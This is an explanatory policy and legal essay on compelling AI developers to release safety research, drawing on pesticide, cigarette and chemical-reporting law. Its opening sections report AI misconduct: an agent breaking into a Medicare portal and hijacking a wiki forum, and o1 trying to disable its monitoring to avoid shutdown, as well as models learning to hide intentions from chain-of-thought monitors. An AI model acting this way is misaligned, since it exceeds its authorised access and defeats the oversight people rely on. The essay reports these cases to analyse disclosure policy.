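# Public-safety arguments for compelling release of privately held AI safety research

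## What governments would be ordering released, and why

Companies that develop artificial intelligence also test their models for dangerous abilities and research ways to control them. Much of what they learn stays inside the company, including some findings that bear on the safety of people outside it. Compelled release is a legal order to hand such research to a government, to other companies or to the public. Makers of pesticides, chemicals and medicines have long faced similar orders. Whether to impose them on AI companies is a more recent question, and the answer depends a good deal on what exactly a government is asking for.

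On 19 June 2026 an AI agent (a model that carries out computer tasks by itself) hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally and had asked it to research medical spending. The company's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, and the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI therefore knew of a hole in a government server about four weeks before the government did. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, and now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026),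 OpenAI apologises for both the access and its response.

### Four kinds of research

The account OpenAI's security team wrote in August is an *incident record*, a company's description of something its system did that caused or could have caused harm. Companies share these records inconsistently. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German wiki forum, which the company had not disclosed when Reuters broke the story in September. In October the company published four more incidents. It rated two of them "critical" and took months to discover or disclose those two, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). A government order can make a company disclose incidents sooner after finding them, but it cannot compel the release of records about incidents the company has not noticed.

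A *hazard finding* is a research result showing that a product or system can cause harm, and it requires no accident. In one test of OpenAI's o1 model, the testers led it to believe that acting on its goal would get it shut down and that someone was monitoring its actions. In 5% of cases it tried to disable the monitoring. OpenAI published that figure itself, and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, cite it as an early warning. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, is a voluntary scheme for releasing more findings of this sort, and six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour came with it. (Misalignment is the field's word for a model acting against its developers' intentions.)

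A company can also hold findings about hazards in another company's products. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026), which describes a WIRED investigation, reports that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project posed as teenagers to see how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI handle suicide, drugs and sex. Meta would know about anything alarming in those chats, but parents would not.

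A *safety method* is a technique that makes a product or system less likely to cause harm, such as chain-of-thought monitoring. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can have a second program read that text for signs of cheating or deceit. OpenAI's researchers found that a model may learn to hide its intentions if the developer applies the monitor during training, a result that Bommasani and colleagues also describe. A competitor who had the monitor but not this warning could easily ruin it by using it in training.

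Lastly, a *dangerous result* is one that would help someone who learned it to cause harm. If a company finds that its model can explain a new route to a biological weapon, the route is a dangerous result, and the fact that the model can explain it is a hazard finding. A sensible order would treat the two differently, but they may appear in the same document. OpenAI's email to Services Australia reported an incident and also described a way to make a government server carry out an outsider's instructions, using a flaw the agency had not yet fixed.

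### Who would receive it

OpenAI sent that email to the people who could close the hole. Posting the same text on its website that morning would have told every hacker who read it where to look. *Submission* means giving information to a government body that keeps it confidential, and *publication* means releasing it to everyone, including competitors. There are many options between the two. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026), a law article on software that makes decisions about people such as loan applicants, argues that disclosure is not all-or-nothing, because different audiences want different information and use it differently. People judged by a system can use the information to improve their chances, fairly or unfairly. The public can use it to check on whoever runs the system. Competitors can copy it or improve on it.

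A government could plausibly order AI safety research released to a regulator, the people affected, vetted researchers, competitors, or the whole public. The case for an order differs for each.

Incident records are most useful to whoever the system harmed or nearly harmed. By the start of October 2026, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Competitors would gain little commercially from those notices, though they might learn which failures to look for in their own agents.

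Hazard findings are useful to nearly everyone. Regulators can act on them, and outside researchers can check whether the tests show what the company thinks they show. For example, Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, a 2025 article arguing for more transparency, cites an independent analyst who reviewed OpenAI's published biological-risk tests for o1-preview. The analyst could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of "high risk", and doubted that OpenAI could either.

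The natural recipients of safety methods are the owner's competitors, because they have other models to make safer. A regulator who receives a method in confidence can check that the company uses it, but no other company's model improves as a result. Releasing the method to competitors would therefore help the public most, but it would also do the most harm to the owner's business.

Each extra reader of a dangerous result adds some risk, so the case for release rarely extends beyond people who can build a defence. Bommasani and colleagues take roughly this position on security flaws. They think developers can publish general facts about a model's risks, particularly risks that other models have already shown, but that the details of a specific vulnerability should go first to people who can fix it.

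Submission to a regulator works only if someone there reads what is submitted. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Bommasani and colleagues favour publication in many cases because governments have limited staff, and because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot a technology's harms.

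### Arguments for an order

There are four public-safety arguments for compelled release and four objections to it. The cases below, from pesticides to cryptography, test each one.

The plainest argument is that people who face a risk are entitled to know about it. A New Mexico jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta for hiding the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. That case concerned social media and awarded damages after the fact rather than ordering disclosure beforehand, but the intuition is the same. A smoker who learns the truth about cigarettes can stop smoking, but individuals cannot meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge, so knowing about the risks mostly gives them a chance to prepare or to press for rules.

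This leads to the argument that officials cannot regulate risks they don't know about. Bommasani and colleagues compare the AI industry with the oil industry, where ExxonMobil researchers modelled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as uncertain or speculative. They say explicitly that AI companies may have quite different motives. But frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, similarly know more than anyone else about what those models can do. A 2024 index of 14 major developers gave them an average score of 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about what they do to reduce those risks.

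The economic argument applies best to safety methods. A company that invents a way to stop its model from helping with weapons gets the benefit in its own product. Each competitor that also adopted the method would make the public safer, but the inventor would gain nothing and might lose a selling point. Because safety knowledge is worth more to society than to its owner, an owner that considers only its own interests will share too little of it. Cofone and Strandburg similarly argue that disclosure decisions should not be left to companies alone, because companies weigh private benefits where the law ought to weigh social ones.

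Companies that disclose voluntarily can also put themselves at a disadvantage. OpenAI's reports of its own incidents brought it headlines about rogue agents, which a competitor with identical incidents would have avoided by not reporting them. Promises have not solved this problem. According to Transformer, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, despite having promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no safety report. (Whether Google broke its promise is arguable, since the text did not clearly require the report to come out alongside the model.) A rule that binds every company removes the disadvantage of disclosing. Bommasani and colleagues also expect companies with poor practices to stand out once everyone discloses.

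### Objections

One objection is that the research belongs to the company that paid for it. In the United States, a government that destroys the research's value by publishing it may have committed a *taking*, for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation. Another objection is that a duty to publish compels speech, which the First Amendment limits. Bommasani and colleagues note that courts are more likely to uphold such a duty when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". An incident record fits that description better than a company's opinion of how dangerous its model might become.

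Compelled release also carries an *information hazard*, a risk of harm from the spread of true information. The risk is most obvious for dangerous results, but it applies to submitting research to a government as well as publishing it, because a single file of every frontier developer's worst findings is an attractive target for theft.

The last objection is that a company which must hand over whatever it finds has a reason to stop looking. The best recent evidence for such a motive comes from social media. Ortutay's (2026) *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach* reports that a former engineering director at Meta used that phrase to jurors in August 2026 to describe Instagram's attitude to users under 13. Meta rejects the claims in that lawsuit. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that court filings also describe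 the company rebuffing internal efforts to study its effects on teenagers' health. Neither story involves an order to release research, so at most they show that a company may prefer not to know, not that a disclosure rule would cause that preference. Still, the Medicare case shows how much can depend on a voluntary search. OpenAI found the breach through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and if it had decided against the review, probably nobody outside the company would have noticed that decision.

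### Trade secrets and the cost of disclosure

The property objection rests mainly on trade secret law. A *trade secret* is information that is commercially valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner does not need to register it.

AI companies rely on trade secrecy more than on patents or copyright, for practical reasons. A patent lasts about twenty years, but the inventor has to publish the invention in enough detail for others to reproduce it, and a training technique can be out of date before the patent office finishes reviewing the application. American courts are also wary of patents on mathematical methods, and many AI techniques amount to that. If a competitor did copy a patented training technique, the owner would have trouble proving it from the outside. Copyright protects the text of a program but not the idea behind it, so anyone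 can legally rewrite the idea in new code. Trade secrecy covers the idea and starts at once. It also covers failed experiments, which are worth money because competitors could learn from them what not to try.

A trade secret lasts only as long as it stays secret, so publication ends it permanently, whereas a patent requires publication and survives it. It therefore matters greatly to the owner whether research is submitted to an agency or published. In 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, available from CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued that the US government has a critical national security interest in protecting the trade secrets of leading AI companies and another in monitoring what those companies build. Toner thought the government could pursue both at once, which submission allows if the agency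 can keep the research secret.

Bommasani and colleagues make the fullest case that companies would lose little by disclosing. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested their report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047. They take no position on particular legislation. On trade secrets, they argue that a developer can publish what its competitors already know with little or no harm to its competitive position, and can give more sensitive commercial information to the government at little risk, assuming the government has good security. They add that companies already produce much of this information for their own use, so reporting it should cost little. Their argument rests on the claim that the industry has not yet reached the "Pareto frontier", the point at which more openness has to mean less commercial advantage or security.

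That claim, which they introduce with "we strongly believe", is a judgement about a young industry, and it seems right for a large share of the material. Releasing incident records would mostly expose a company to embarrassment and lawsuits, not reveal competitive secrets. Many hazard findings concern weaknesses that models from different developers share. Deciding what competitors already know is harder, because the company that wants to keep the secret is usually best placed to say. Cofone and Strandburg warn against taking such claims at face value. They propose that certain warning signs in a system's pattern of errors would create a presumption in favour of disclosure, and the company would then have to justify its secrecy. They designed this for systems that sort people, where someone can count the errors, and the equivalent signal is less clear for a model that might help build a weapon.

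The two-part rule is least useful when one company has a safety method that the others lack. Publishing the method would give away any commercial advantage it provided, while submitting it to a regulator would not make competitors' models any safer.

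## Pesticide data and cigarette ingredients: when disclosure takes property

Most of the American law on whether a government must pay for publishing a company's secrets comes from two cases, one about pesticides and one about cigarettes. Monsanto won very little in 1984, while the tobacco companies won outright in 2002. The judges in the two cases disagreed about nearly every step of the argument, and an AI company resisting an order to release research would rely on those disagreements.

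### What Monsanto had to hand over

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) of 1947 required manufacturers to register every pesticide before selling it across state lines, and to supply test data if the government asked. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took over the program in 1970. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing the health, safety and environmental data it submitted. It guarded the data closely because they could save a competitor years of testing.

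In 1978 Congress changed the rules to let EPA use one company's data to judge another company's application. For ten years, the company that produced data on a new active ingredient had exclusive use of them. Later applicants could use data not covered by this exclusivity if they offered to pay, and fifteen years after the data were submitted, they could use them for free. If the companies could not agree on a price, either could demand binding arbitration, and a data owner who refused to take part lost the right to payment.

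The 1978 amendments also let EPA release the results of safety tests to qualified members of the public who asked, even if the results were trade secrets. EPA could not release manufacturing processes or some details about inert ingredients unless it found that doing so was necessary to protect health or the environment from an unreasonable risk. It also needed the owner's consent before giving data to a foreign or multinational pesticide company.

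Monsanto sued, and the trial judge agreed that the law gave competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense". The judge also thought the public could learn all it needed from EPA's approval and the product label. The judge declared the provisions unconstitutional and barred EPA from using them.

The Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the decision, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984), reports that the Supreme Court upheld the provisions. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, stresses that EPA could not reuse some of the data without compensation. Both accounts are fair, but the Court did not strike down any of the provisions. It found "no constitutional infirmity in the challenged provisions", vacated the trial judge's decision and sent the case back. In their last footnote, the justices added that nothing in the opinion prohibits EPA from using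 or disclosing Monsanto's data as the statute allows. Monsanto was left with a possible claim for money, covering only data it had submitted during one six-year period.

### The promise Congress made in 1972

The justices first considered whether research data can be property. They looked to the law of Missouri, Monsanto's home state, which treats trade secrets as property. Like other property, a trade secret can be sold or placed in a trust. The Court therefore held that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets wherever state law recognises them as property.

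The harder question was whether EPA would be *taking* that property. The Court relied on Monsanto's reasonable investment-backed expectations, meaning what an owner could fairly count on from the law when investing in the property. Those expectations depended on the law in force on the day Monsanto submitted each set of data.

For data submitted from October 1978 on, the statute specified what EPA could reuse and publish. Monsanto knew these terms and submitted the data because it wanted the registration, so it had little ground to object when EPA followed them.

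FIFRA had no provision on disclosing data submitted before 22 October 1972. For that data, Monsanto pointed to the Trade Secrets Act, a general law that makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The Court did not accept this as a promise of secrecy. It thought that a company in an industry under heavy regulation and public scrutiny had to recognize that the government might one day decide publication was in the public interest.

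Between those dates, the statute let a company mark its data as trade secrets. If EPA agreed with that label, it could not publish the data or use them for a competitor without the company's consent. Monsanto had submitted its studies under that explicit guarantee, and the Court held that breaking it could be a taking. Monsanto would still have to show that the data were trade secrets under Missouri law, that it had marked them at the time, and that arbitration had not compensated it for their lost market value.

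Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed with the majority about the pre-1972 data. The Trade Secrets Act threatened officials with criminal penalties for disclosure, whereas the 1972 guarantee prescribed none unless the official intended fraud. She could not see why the weaker rule created an expectation of secrecy if the stronger one did not. This is a good objection, and the majority did little to answer it. O'Connor would have treated publication of these data as a taking, but she wanted more evidence on whether EPA could reuse them internally. Monsanto might lose business in the United States through internal reuse, but such reuse would not give the data to competitors abroad.

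A taking is lawful if it serves a public use and the government pays. Monsanto argued that reuse mainly benefited its competitors. The Court ruled that avoiding duplicate research and getting new products to market sooner was a sufficient public purpose, even if competitors benefited most directly. By the same reasoning, a law that gave one AI developer's safety method to the others would probably serve a public use.

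FIFRA required the later applicant to pay the data's owner for reuse. The Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, a separate federal agency, supplied the arbitrator. If the award was less than the owner's loss, the owner could sue the United States for the difference under the Tucker Act, which allows constitutional claims for money against the federal government. FIFRA offered no payment for publication, so the owner of a published secret could rely only on the Tucker Act. Because owners could sue for compensation, a judge could not block EPA in advance.

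The Supreme Court declined to rule on Monsanto's objections to the arbitration because no arbitration had yet happened, although Musser writes that EPA itself oversaw the arbitration and that the Court "blessed" the system. A year later, in *Thomas v. Union Carbide*, the Court rejected an argument that binding arbitration with almost no judicial review took over work the Constitution reserves for courts.

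### Lost sales and lost advantage

If Monsanto's studies showed that its weedkiller caused tumours in rats and EPA published them, farmers might buy something else and Monsanto would lose a lot of money. According to footnote 15 of the opinion, this loss would not be the taking of a trade secret, because it "stems from a decrease in the value of the pesticide to consumers". A trade secret's value is the advantage it gives its owner over competitors. If a competitor used the same studies to register its own weedkiller, Monsanto would lose that advantage and might have a claim.

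This is very helpful to a government that wants to publish hazard findings. If a developer's tests show that its model can guide a beginner through making a toxin, publication may drive away customers and attract lawsuits, but the developer cannot claim those losses as the taking of a trade secret. The same goes for incident records, since a company embarrassed by what its agent did has not lost a competitive advantage.

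But the footnote's exception depends on the kind of loss that disclosure causes, not on the kind of document disclosed. Monsanto's studies tested whether its products were harmful, and they still counted as trade secrets because a competitor could use them to get a registration. AI test results have less of this value, since showing that one company's model is safe does little to show that another's is. The tests themselves may be worth copying, though, especially if experts spent months writing the questions. Some hazard findings, such as OpenAI's warning about using a chain-of-thought monitor in training, are also useful know-how that competitors would otherwise have to pay to learn.

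It can be difficult to explain a hazard without revealing the manufacturing process behind it, as an old drug case shows. *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (Morten, 2023) describes how Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors found deadly contamination in an antibiotic made by the Winthrop Chemical Company in 1941. Winthrop had put machines for making two different drugs side by side in one room, so workers could easily mix up the tablets. The company wanted to keep its manufacturing process secret, but the FDA publicised the machines' placement along with the contamination. If the FDA had announced only that the tablets were dangerous, other manufacturers would have learned much less about how to avoid the same accident.

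The footnote weakens the government's case for compelling release of a safety method. The Court said that a taking may occur when publication lets a competitor "use the disclosed data to improve its own technology". Letting competitors do this is the whole purpose of ordering a developer to share a safety method, so the owner's claim for compensation gets stronger as the method becomes more useful to them.

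Congress and the FDA had already drawn roughly this line between safety data and manufacturing methods. In a reply brief in the Monsanto case, the Justice Department (1984) said that FDA rules opened safety data on food additives to the public, and that FIFRA protected only formulas and manufacturing processes as trade secrets. The second point was a little too strong, because EPA can release process information in cases of unreasonable risk. But that exception is narrow, and an AI law could copy it by requiring developers to publish hazards routinely and methods only when the danger requires it.

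### An imaginary order

Suppose Congress ordered every frontier developer to publish full technical details of its safeguards against biological-weapons requests. Alder, an invented company, has spent $30 million on a filter that blocks these requests and rarely blocks a legitimate biology question. Universities pay extra for Alder's model because the filters on competing models keep blocking their students' legitimate questions. No law has ever guaranteed that Alder could keep the details of its filter secret.

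Alder's lawyers would probably start with the total-loss rule. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, however good the reason for it. They would argue that publication does the same to a trade secret. Alder could still use its filter, but the Monsanto opinion treated that sort of remaining usefulness as irrelevant, because a trade secret's value lies in keeping others out. But *Lucas* was about land, and the Court warned there that regulation can make other kinds of property worthless without the government owing compensation.

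If the total-loss rule does not apply, a court weighs three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). One is economic impact, which here means what Alder stands to lose when its competitors get the filter, such as the extra money from universities, rather than the $30 million it spent. The loss could be far more than $30 million, or far less if competitors were about to invent something similar.

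A court would also look at Alder's reasonable investment-backed expectations. Alder built the filter when state law protected trade secrets and no statute required publication. The government would reply that anyone building a system that might help with biological weapons should expect regulation, as pesticide makers should have before 1972. But Alder's position looks better than Monsanto's, because pesticides had been under federal regulation since 1910 and AI has no comparable history.

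The last factor, the "character" of the government's action, is notoriously vague. Courts ask roughly whether the government is adjusting how people use their property for the common good or taking the property over. Publishing the filter ends Alder's right to exclude others, which looks like taking the property over. But preventing biological attacks is about as weighty a purpose as a government can have. A court would still ask whether publication was a sensible way to achieve it, particularly if Congress could have had the filter licensed to other developers in confidence.

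No formula determines how much each factor counts. Alder would have a reasonable claim for compensation, but it probably could not block a federal order, since it could sue for compensation afterwards. If Congress had required Alder to submit the details to an agency that kept them secret, Alder would keep its advantage and have very little to sue over.

### Massachusetts and the cigarette recipes

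In 1996 Massachusetts passed a law requiring tobacco companies to report the additives in each brand they sold there, in descending order of quantity. The state's health department could publish this information if it had a reasonable scientific basis for thinking that publication "could reduce risks to public health". The state attorney general first had to advise that publication would not be an unconstitutional taking.

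Tobacco companies already made other disclosures without complaint, according to the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002). They gave the federal government a combined list of ingredients that did not identify brands. Texas received ingredients brand by brand but kept trade secrets confidential. Minnesota published reports on a few harmful substances, including arsenic and formaldehyde. The Massachusetts law went further by letting the state publish a brand's whole list. The companies had tried and failed to copy each other's brands by chemical analysis. They argued that a ranked list would make copying much easier, and Massachusetts did not dispute this.

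The First Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, ruled for the companies by two votes to one. According to Musser, this is the only time a court has struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons, so it is hard to say what the case established.

Judge Juan Torruella weighed all three Penn Central factors. The companies had some reasonable expectation of secrecy, because Massachusetts had long protected trade secrets and no other government published complete lists for each brand. The economic impact could be enormous, because brands such as Marlboro were worth billions of dollars. But Torruella thought these two factors might not be enough, and decided the case on the character of the law. The law would destroy the trade secrets completely, and it required only a finding that publication "could" help.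 Torruella also doubted that publication would help much, because a harmful additive might go unnoticed in a long list. A short warning about that additive could inform smokers better.

Judge Bruce Selya thought most of this unnecessary. On Selya's reading of *Monsanto*, an owner who reasonably expects secrecy is entitled to compensation when the government publishes, and the court need not ask how good the government's reasons are. Selya also favoured extending the total-loss rule from land to trade secrets, since the value of each depends on the right to keep others out. (Musser's summary gives only this part of Selya's reasoning, but it was the second of two grounds.)

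Judge Kermit Lipez dissented, though he agreed with Torruella that publishing a complete list would almost certainly be a taking. The companies had challenged the law before the state published anything. Lipez pointed out that the state might release only the names of harmful ingredients, which would harm the companies much less and serve public health better. State regulations also promised confidentiality until publication and gave companies sixty days' notice, during which they could sue to prevent publication. Lipez would have let the law stand and dealt with any excessive disclosure if it happened.

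Under Torruella's approach, a government can defend an order to release AI safety research with good evidence that publication would prevent serious harm. Under Selya's, that evidence makes no difference once the owner has a reasonable expectation of secrecy, although the government can still publish if it pays the owner.

Torruella noted that courts normally cannot block a taking if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards, but Massachusetts had failed to raise this objection on appeal, so the injunction stood. Musser instead attributes the fall of the whole statute to its having "provided no mechanism for compensation", which was a weakness but not the opinion's reason for the injunction. *Knick v. Township of Scott*, a 2019 Supreme Court decision that Morten cites, confirms that courts will not block a taking as long as the owner can get compensation. A state that defended a similar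 law today might therefore have to pay compensation rather than face an injunction.

### Is selling a product a privilege?

Monsanto and the tobacco companies could have kept their secrets by not selling in the regulated markets. Each therefore argued that the government had imposed an *unconstitutional condition* by making them give up their constitutional right to compensation for their property in exchange for permission to do business.

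The Supreme Court rejected the argument in Monsanto's case. It reasoned that a company submits data voluntarily if it knows the terms and gets the advantages of registration in return, as long as the terms are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Monsanto could keep its data secret by selling a pesticide only in foreign markets, but a choice between accepting the terms and leaving the American market is voluntary only in a limited sense.

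Later decisions put more weight on what Monsanto had received in exchange for its data. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the Supreme Court called registration a "valuable Government benefit" and said that permission to build on one's own land is not such a benefit. Torruella and Selya applied this distinction to cigarettes. Torruella reasoned that Monsanto had received a registration and a period of exclusive use, while Massachusetts offered only the right to keep selling a legal product. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government could not make raisin growers surrender part of their crop as a condition of selling the rest, and distinguished *Monsanto* by noting that raisins are not dangerous pesticides.

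The law professor Amy Kapczynski argues in *The Public History of Trade Secrets* (2022) that the distinction between registration and the right to sell is mostly an illusion. She points out that without FIFRA, Monsanto could have sold pesticides without submitting any data, so registration gave back a freedom that the statute had taken away. This seems right, and it makes Torruella's distinction look rather artificial. But courts have used the distinction, so an AI law that granted developers a licence with real advantages would probably be legally safer than one that ordered anyone selling a model to publish. *Horne* may also help the government, because a model that could assist with weapons is more like a pesticide than a raisin. However, the Massachusetts law was struck down in 2002 even though cigarettes are dangerous.

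### How strong is the property right?

Scholars disagree about whether *Monsanto* went too far in protecting trade secrets or not far enough. The law professor Richard Epstein stresses how much intellectual property has in common with land and other physical property. Epstein (2004), in *The Constitutional Protection of Trade Secrets Under the Takings Clause*, criticises both *Monsanto* and *Philip Morris* for relying on a distinction between physical takings, where the government seizes something, and regulatory takings, where it restricts what an owner can do. Epstein calls that distinction "intellectually indefensible". If a government had to pay for seizing a laboratory, it is fair to ask why it should pay less readily for destroying the value of what the laboratory discovered. A memorandum from the Heritage Foundation (2021) makes a related historical case, that federal courts in the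 nineteenth century already protected patents and other intellectual property under the Constitution. (Kapczynski notes that the tobacco companies had hired Epstein in their case against Massachusetts. That is worth knowing, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.)

Kapczynski, by contrast, describes earlier cases in which courts upheld disclosure requirements. In 1892 Minnesota's highest court upheld a law requiring sellers of a lard substitute to list its ingredients and their approximate proportions. It held that nobody has a constitutional right to keep secret what is in food sold to the public. In 1918 New York's highest court upheld an ordinance that made sellers of patent medicines disclose their ingredients to the health department. A year later, in *Corn Products Refining Co. v. Eddy*, the Supreme Court upheld a labelling law challenged by the maker of "Mary Jane" syrup. It said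 that a manufacturer's right to secrecy is subject to the state's power to require "that the nature of the product be fairly set forth". Kapczynski draws from these cases the broad rule that companies that sell to the public cannot use trade secrets to block the release of information relevant to their products, or demand payment for it.

The cases support much of that rule, but less decisively than Kapczynski suggests. The New York ordinance kept the formulas within the health department. The court said that this limit did not make the ordinance invalid, but it did not have to decide whether the city could publish the formulas. Torruella noted that the recipe for Mary Jane was already on its label, so the Supreme Court had no real secret to consider. He also thought that "fair information" might mean less than a full list. Even under Kapczynski's rule, it is unclear whether AI developers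 would have to disclose their safety methods. A buyer has an obvious interest in knowing whether a model can be tricked into helping with a weapon, but a much weaker interest in knowing how the developer trained the filter that prevents it.

Morten, also a law professor, argues more narrowly that publishing what a company submits is not a taking if the agency never promised secrecy. A regulator could use this claim more easily. An agency that has promised secrecy can still publish for a public purpose, but it may have to pay. Morten also proposes that agencies give researchers access to sensitive data under binding conditions while keeping competitors out. This would suit hazard findings, which outsiders can check without competing with the owner, but it would do much less for safety methods, which need to reach competitors.

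Morten's reading fits what the Supreme Court said about the pre-1972 data, but companies can get around it by objecting before they submit anything. Torruella held that such a company is in a different position from one that submitted its secrets knowing the terms. An AI developer with good lawyers would therefore sue before complying, as xAI did in its takings claim against California's training-data law.

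After *Philip Morris*, other courts often rejected takings claims, including one over insurance data in Maine that failed partly because insurance is so heavily regulated. But Kapczynski argues that the threat of a claim has shaped laws more than the rulings have. In Nevada, drug companies sued over a law declaring that drug prices were not trade secrets. State officials reinterpreted the law to forbid disclosure of anything that counted as a trade secret, and the companies settled. In Texas, companies reporting the chemicals used in 12,140 instances of fracking claimed secrecy 10,120 times. Developers could use the redaction rules in AI statutes just as heavily if nobody checks what they leave out.

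### Drafting around a takings claim

Musser offers four suggestions to lawmakers who want AI companies to disclose more without losing in court. The simplest is to rely less on disclosure. A law could require a model to meet a numerical standard, or make its developer liable for harm, without requiring the developer to publish its methods. This would avoid the property problem, but regulators would need to know what standard to set, and hazard findings are often the best evidence for that.

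Musser also advises lawmakers to make disclosure a condition of some benefit, such as a licence to operate a model, and to say plainly that the government may publish what it receives. This follows the treatment of Monsanto's post-1978 data. However, a developer that expects publication has less reason to write candidly. A better rule might promise secrecy for methods but not for hazard findings, so that developers know in advance which parts could become public.

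The third suggestion is a compensation procedure, for which the pesticide law is a useful model. Each competitor that adopted a safety method could pay its inventor, with an arbitrator setting the price if they disagreed. The inventor would have a reason to keep doing the research, and courts would have less reason to strike down the law. Valuation would be difficult, because the Supreme Court's measure was the loss in the data's market value, and there is no open market for a secret that its owner has never offered for sale. The scheme would also work only if the method went to identifiable companies. If a government published it openly, many users would never pay, and taxpayers would owe the difference.

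Finally, Musser tells regulators to be ready to argue in court for exceptions to the duty to compensate. Governments can sometimes take property in an emergency without paying, and states have traditionally had more freedom to restrict property to protect public health. Musser thinks these principles might extend to frontier developers' safety testing. The emergency exception would fit best if a developer knew how to stop an attack under way and refused to tell anyone, but it fits a routine annual report badly. The public health argument is broader, but Massachusetts made it about cigarettes and lost, because Torruella was not convinced that publishing full recipes would make smokers safer. An AI regulator would need evidence that publishing the particular information it wanted to release would reduce a particular harm.

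## DuPont and the duty to report chemical hazards

Monsanto submitted its studies to get a registration. Since 1977, American chemical companies have also had to hand over some of their research without getting anything in return. A company that learns one of its chemicals may be seriously harmful has to tell EPA, even if EPA hasn't asked. This duty is the closest precedent for ordering AI developers to hand over their hazard findings. The best-known alleged violation is DuPont's handling of a chemical called PFOA.

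### What a company must report

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical to inform EPA immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that it presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. They need not report if they know that EPA has already been adequately informed. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* traces the rule to a concern that manufacturers had been slow to disclose evidence of dangers, such as the rare liver cancer that vinyl chloride gave workers.

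Companies required to report "immediately" now have 30 calendar days, according to EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, but they must phone in a contamination emergency as soon as they know about it. Reporting is fairly cheap. EPA estimates that each notice takes about 50 hours of staff time and costs about $5,000. It received about 550 notices a year from about 35 companies from 2022 to 2024.

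The standard of evidence is deliberately low. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that reportable information usually does not prove that a risk exists. A company should weigh how serious an effect is against how likely it is, and the more serious the effect, the less the amount of exposure matters. If an animal study finds a significant increase in tumours or birth defects, the company should consider reporting it at once. It should not first assess all the evidence itself and decide that the study is probably wrong, as EPA had found companies doing.

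An AI law could borrow this standard by requiring a developer to report immediately any test showing that a model gave beginners substantial help with a biological weapon. The developer would not first decide whether a real attacker would succeed, because it has an interest in deciding that the attacker would fail.

EPA also expects companies to tell employees who raise a concern internally whether the company reported it to the agency. If it did not, the company must tell them they have a protected right to go to EPA directly.

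### What EPA can publish

Section 14 of the act protects confidential business information that companies send to EPA, but it largely excludes health and safety studies from that protection. EPA can publish a study of any chemical on the market, and it cannot refuse a freedom-of-information request for the study on the ground that it is confidential business information.

Like the pesticide law, section 14 separates hazard findings from manufacturing details. It protects from disclosure the parts of a study that reveal how a company makes or processes the chemical, or the proportions of the ingredients in a mixture. EPA must disclose even these if it determines that disclosure is necessary to protect people from an unreasonable risk, and it may not consider the cost to the company when it decides.

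Companies and environmental groups have fought over whether the name of the chemical is part of the study. Beveridge & Diamond (2018), a law firm, argued that Congress meant to protect confidential chemical identities while disclosing the studies. Earthjustice (2012), an environmental law group opposing the chemical industry's trade association, had argued that the law's text protects only process and mixture details. Earthjustice's reading fits the wording better, although a molecular structure can stay secret if it would reveal a manufacturing process. Companies claimed secrecy for the names of more than 40% of the chemicals in reports filed in fiscal years 2006 to 2009. Richard Denison of the Environmental Defense Fund complained that the public learned only that "some unnamed chemical may be dangerous" (Common Dreams, 2010). A law that let AI developers publish test results without naming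 the model would have the same problem.

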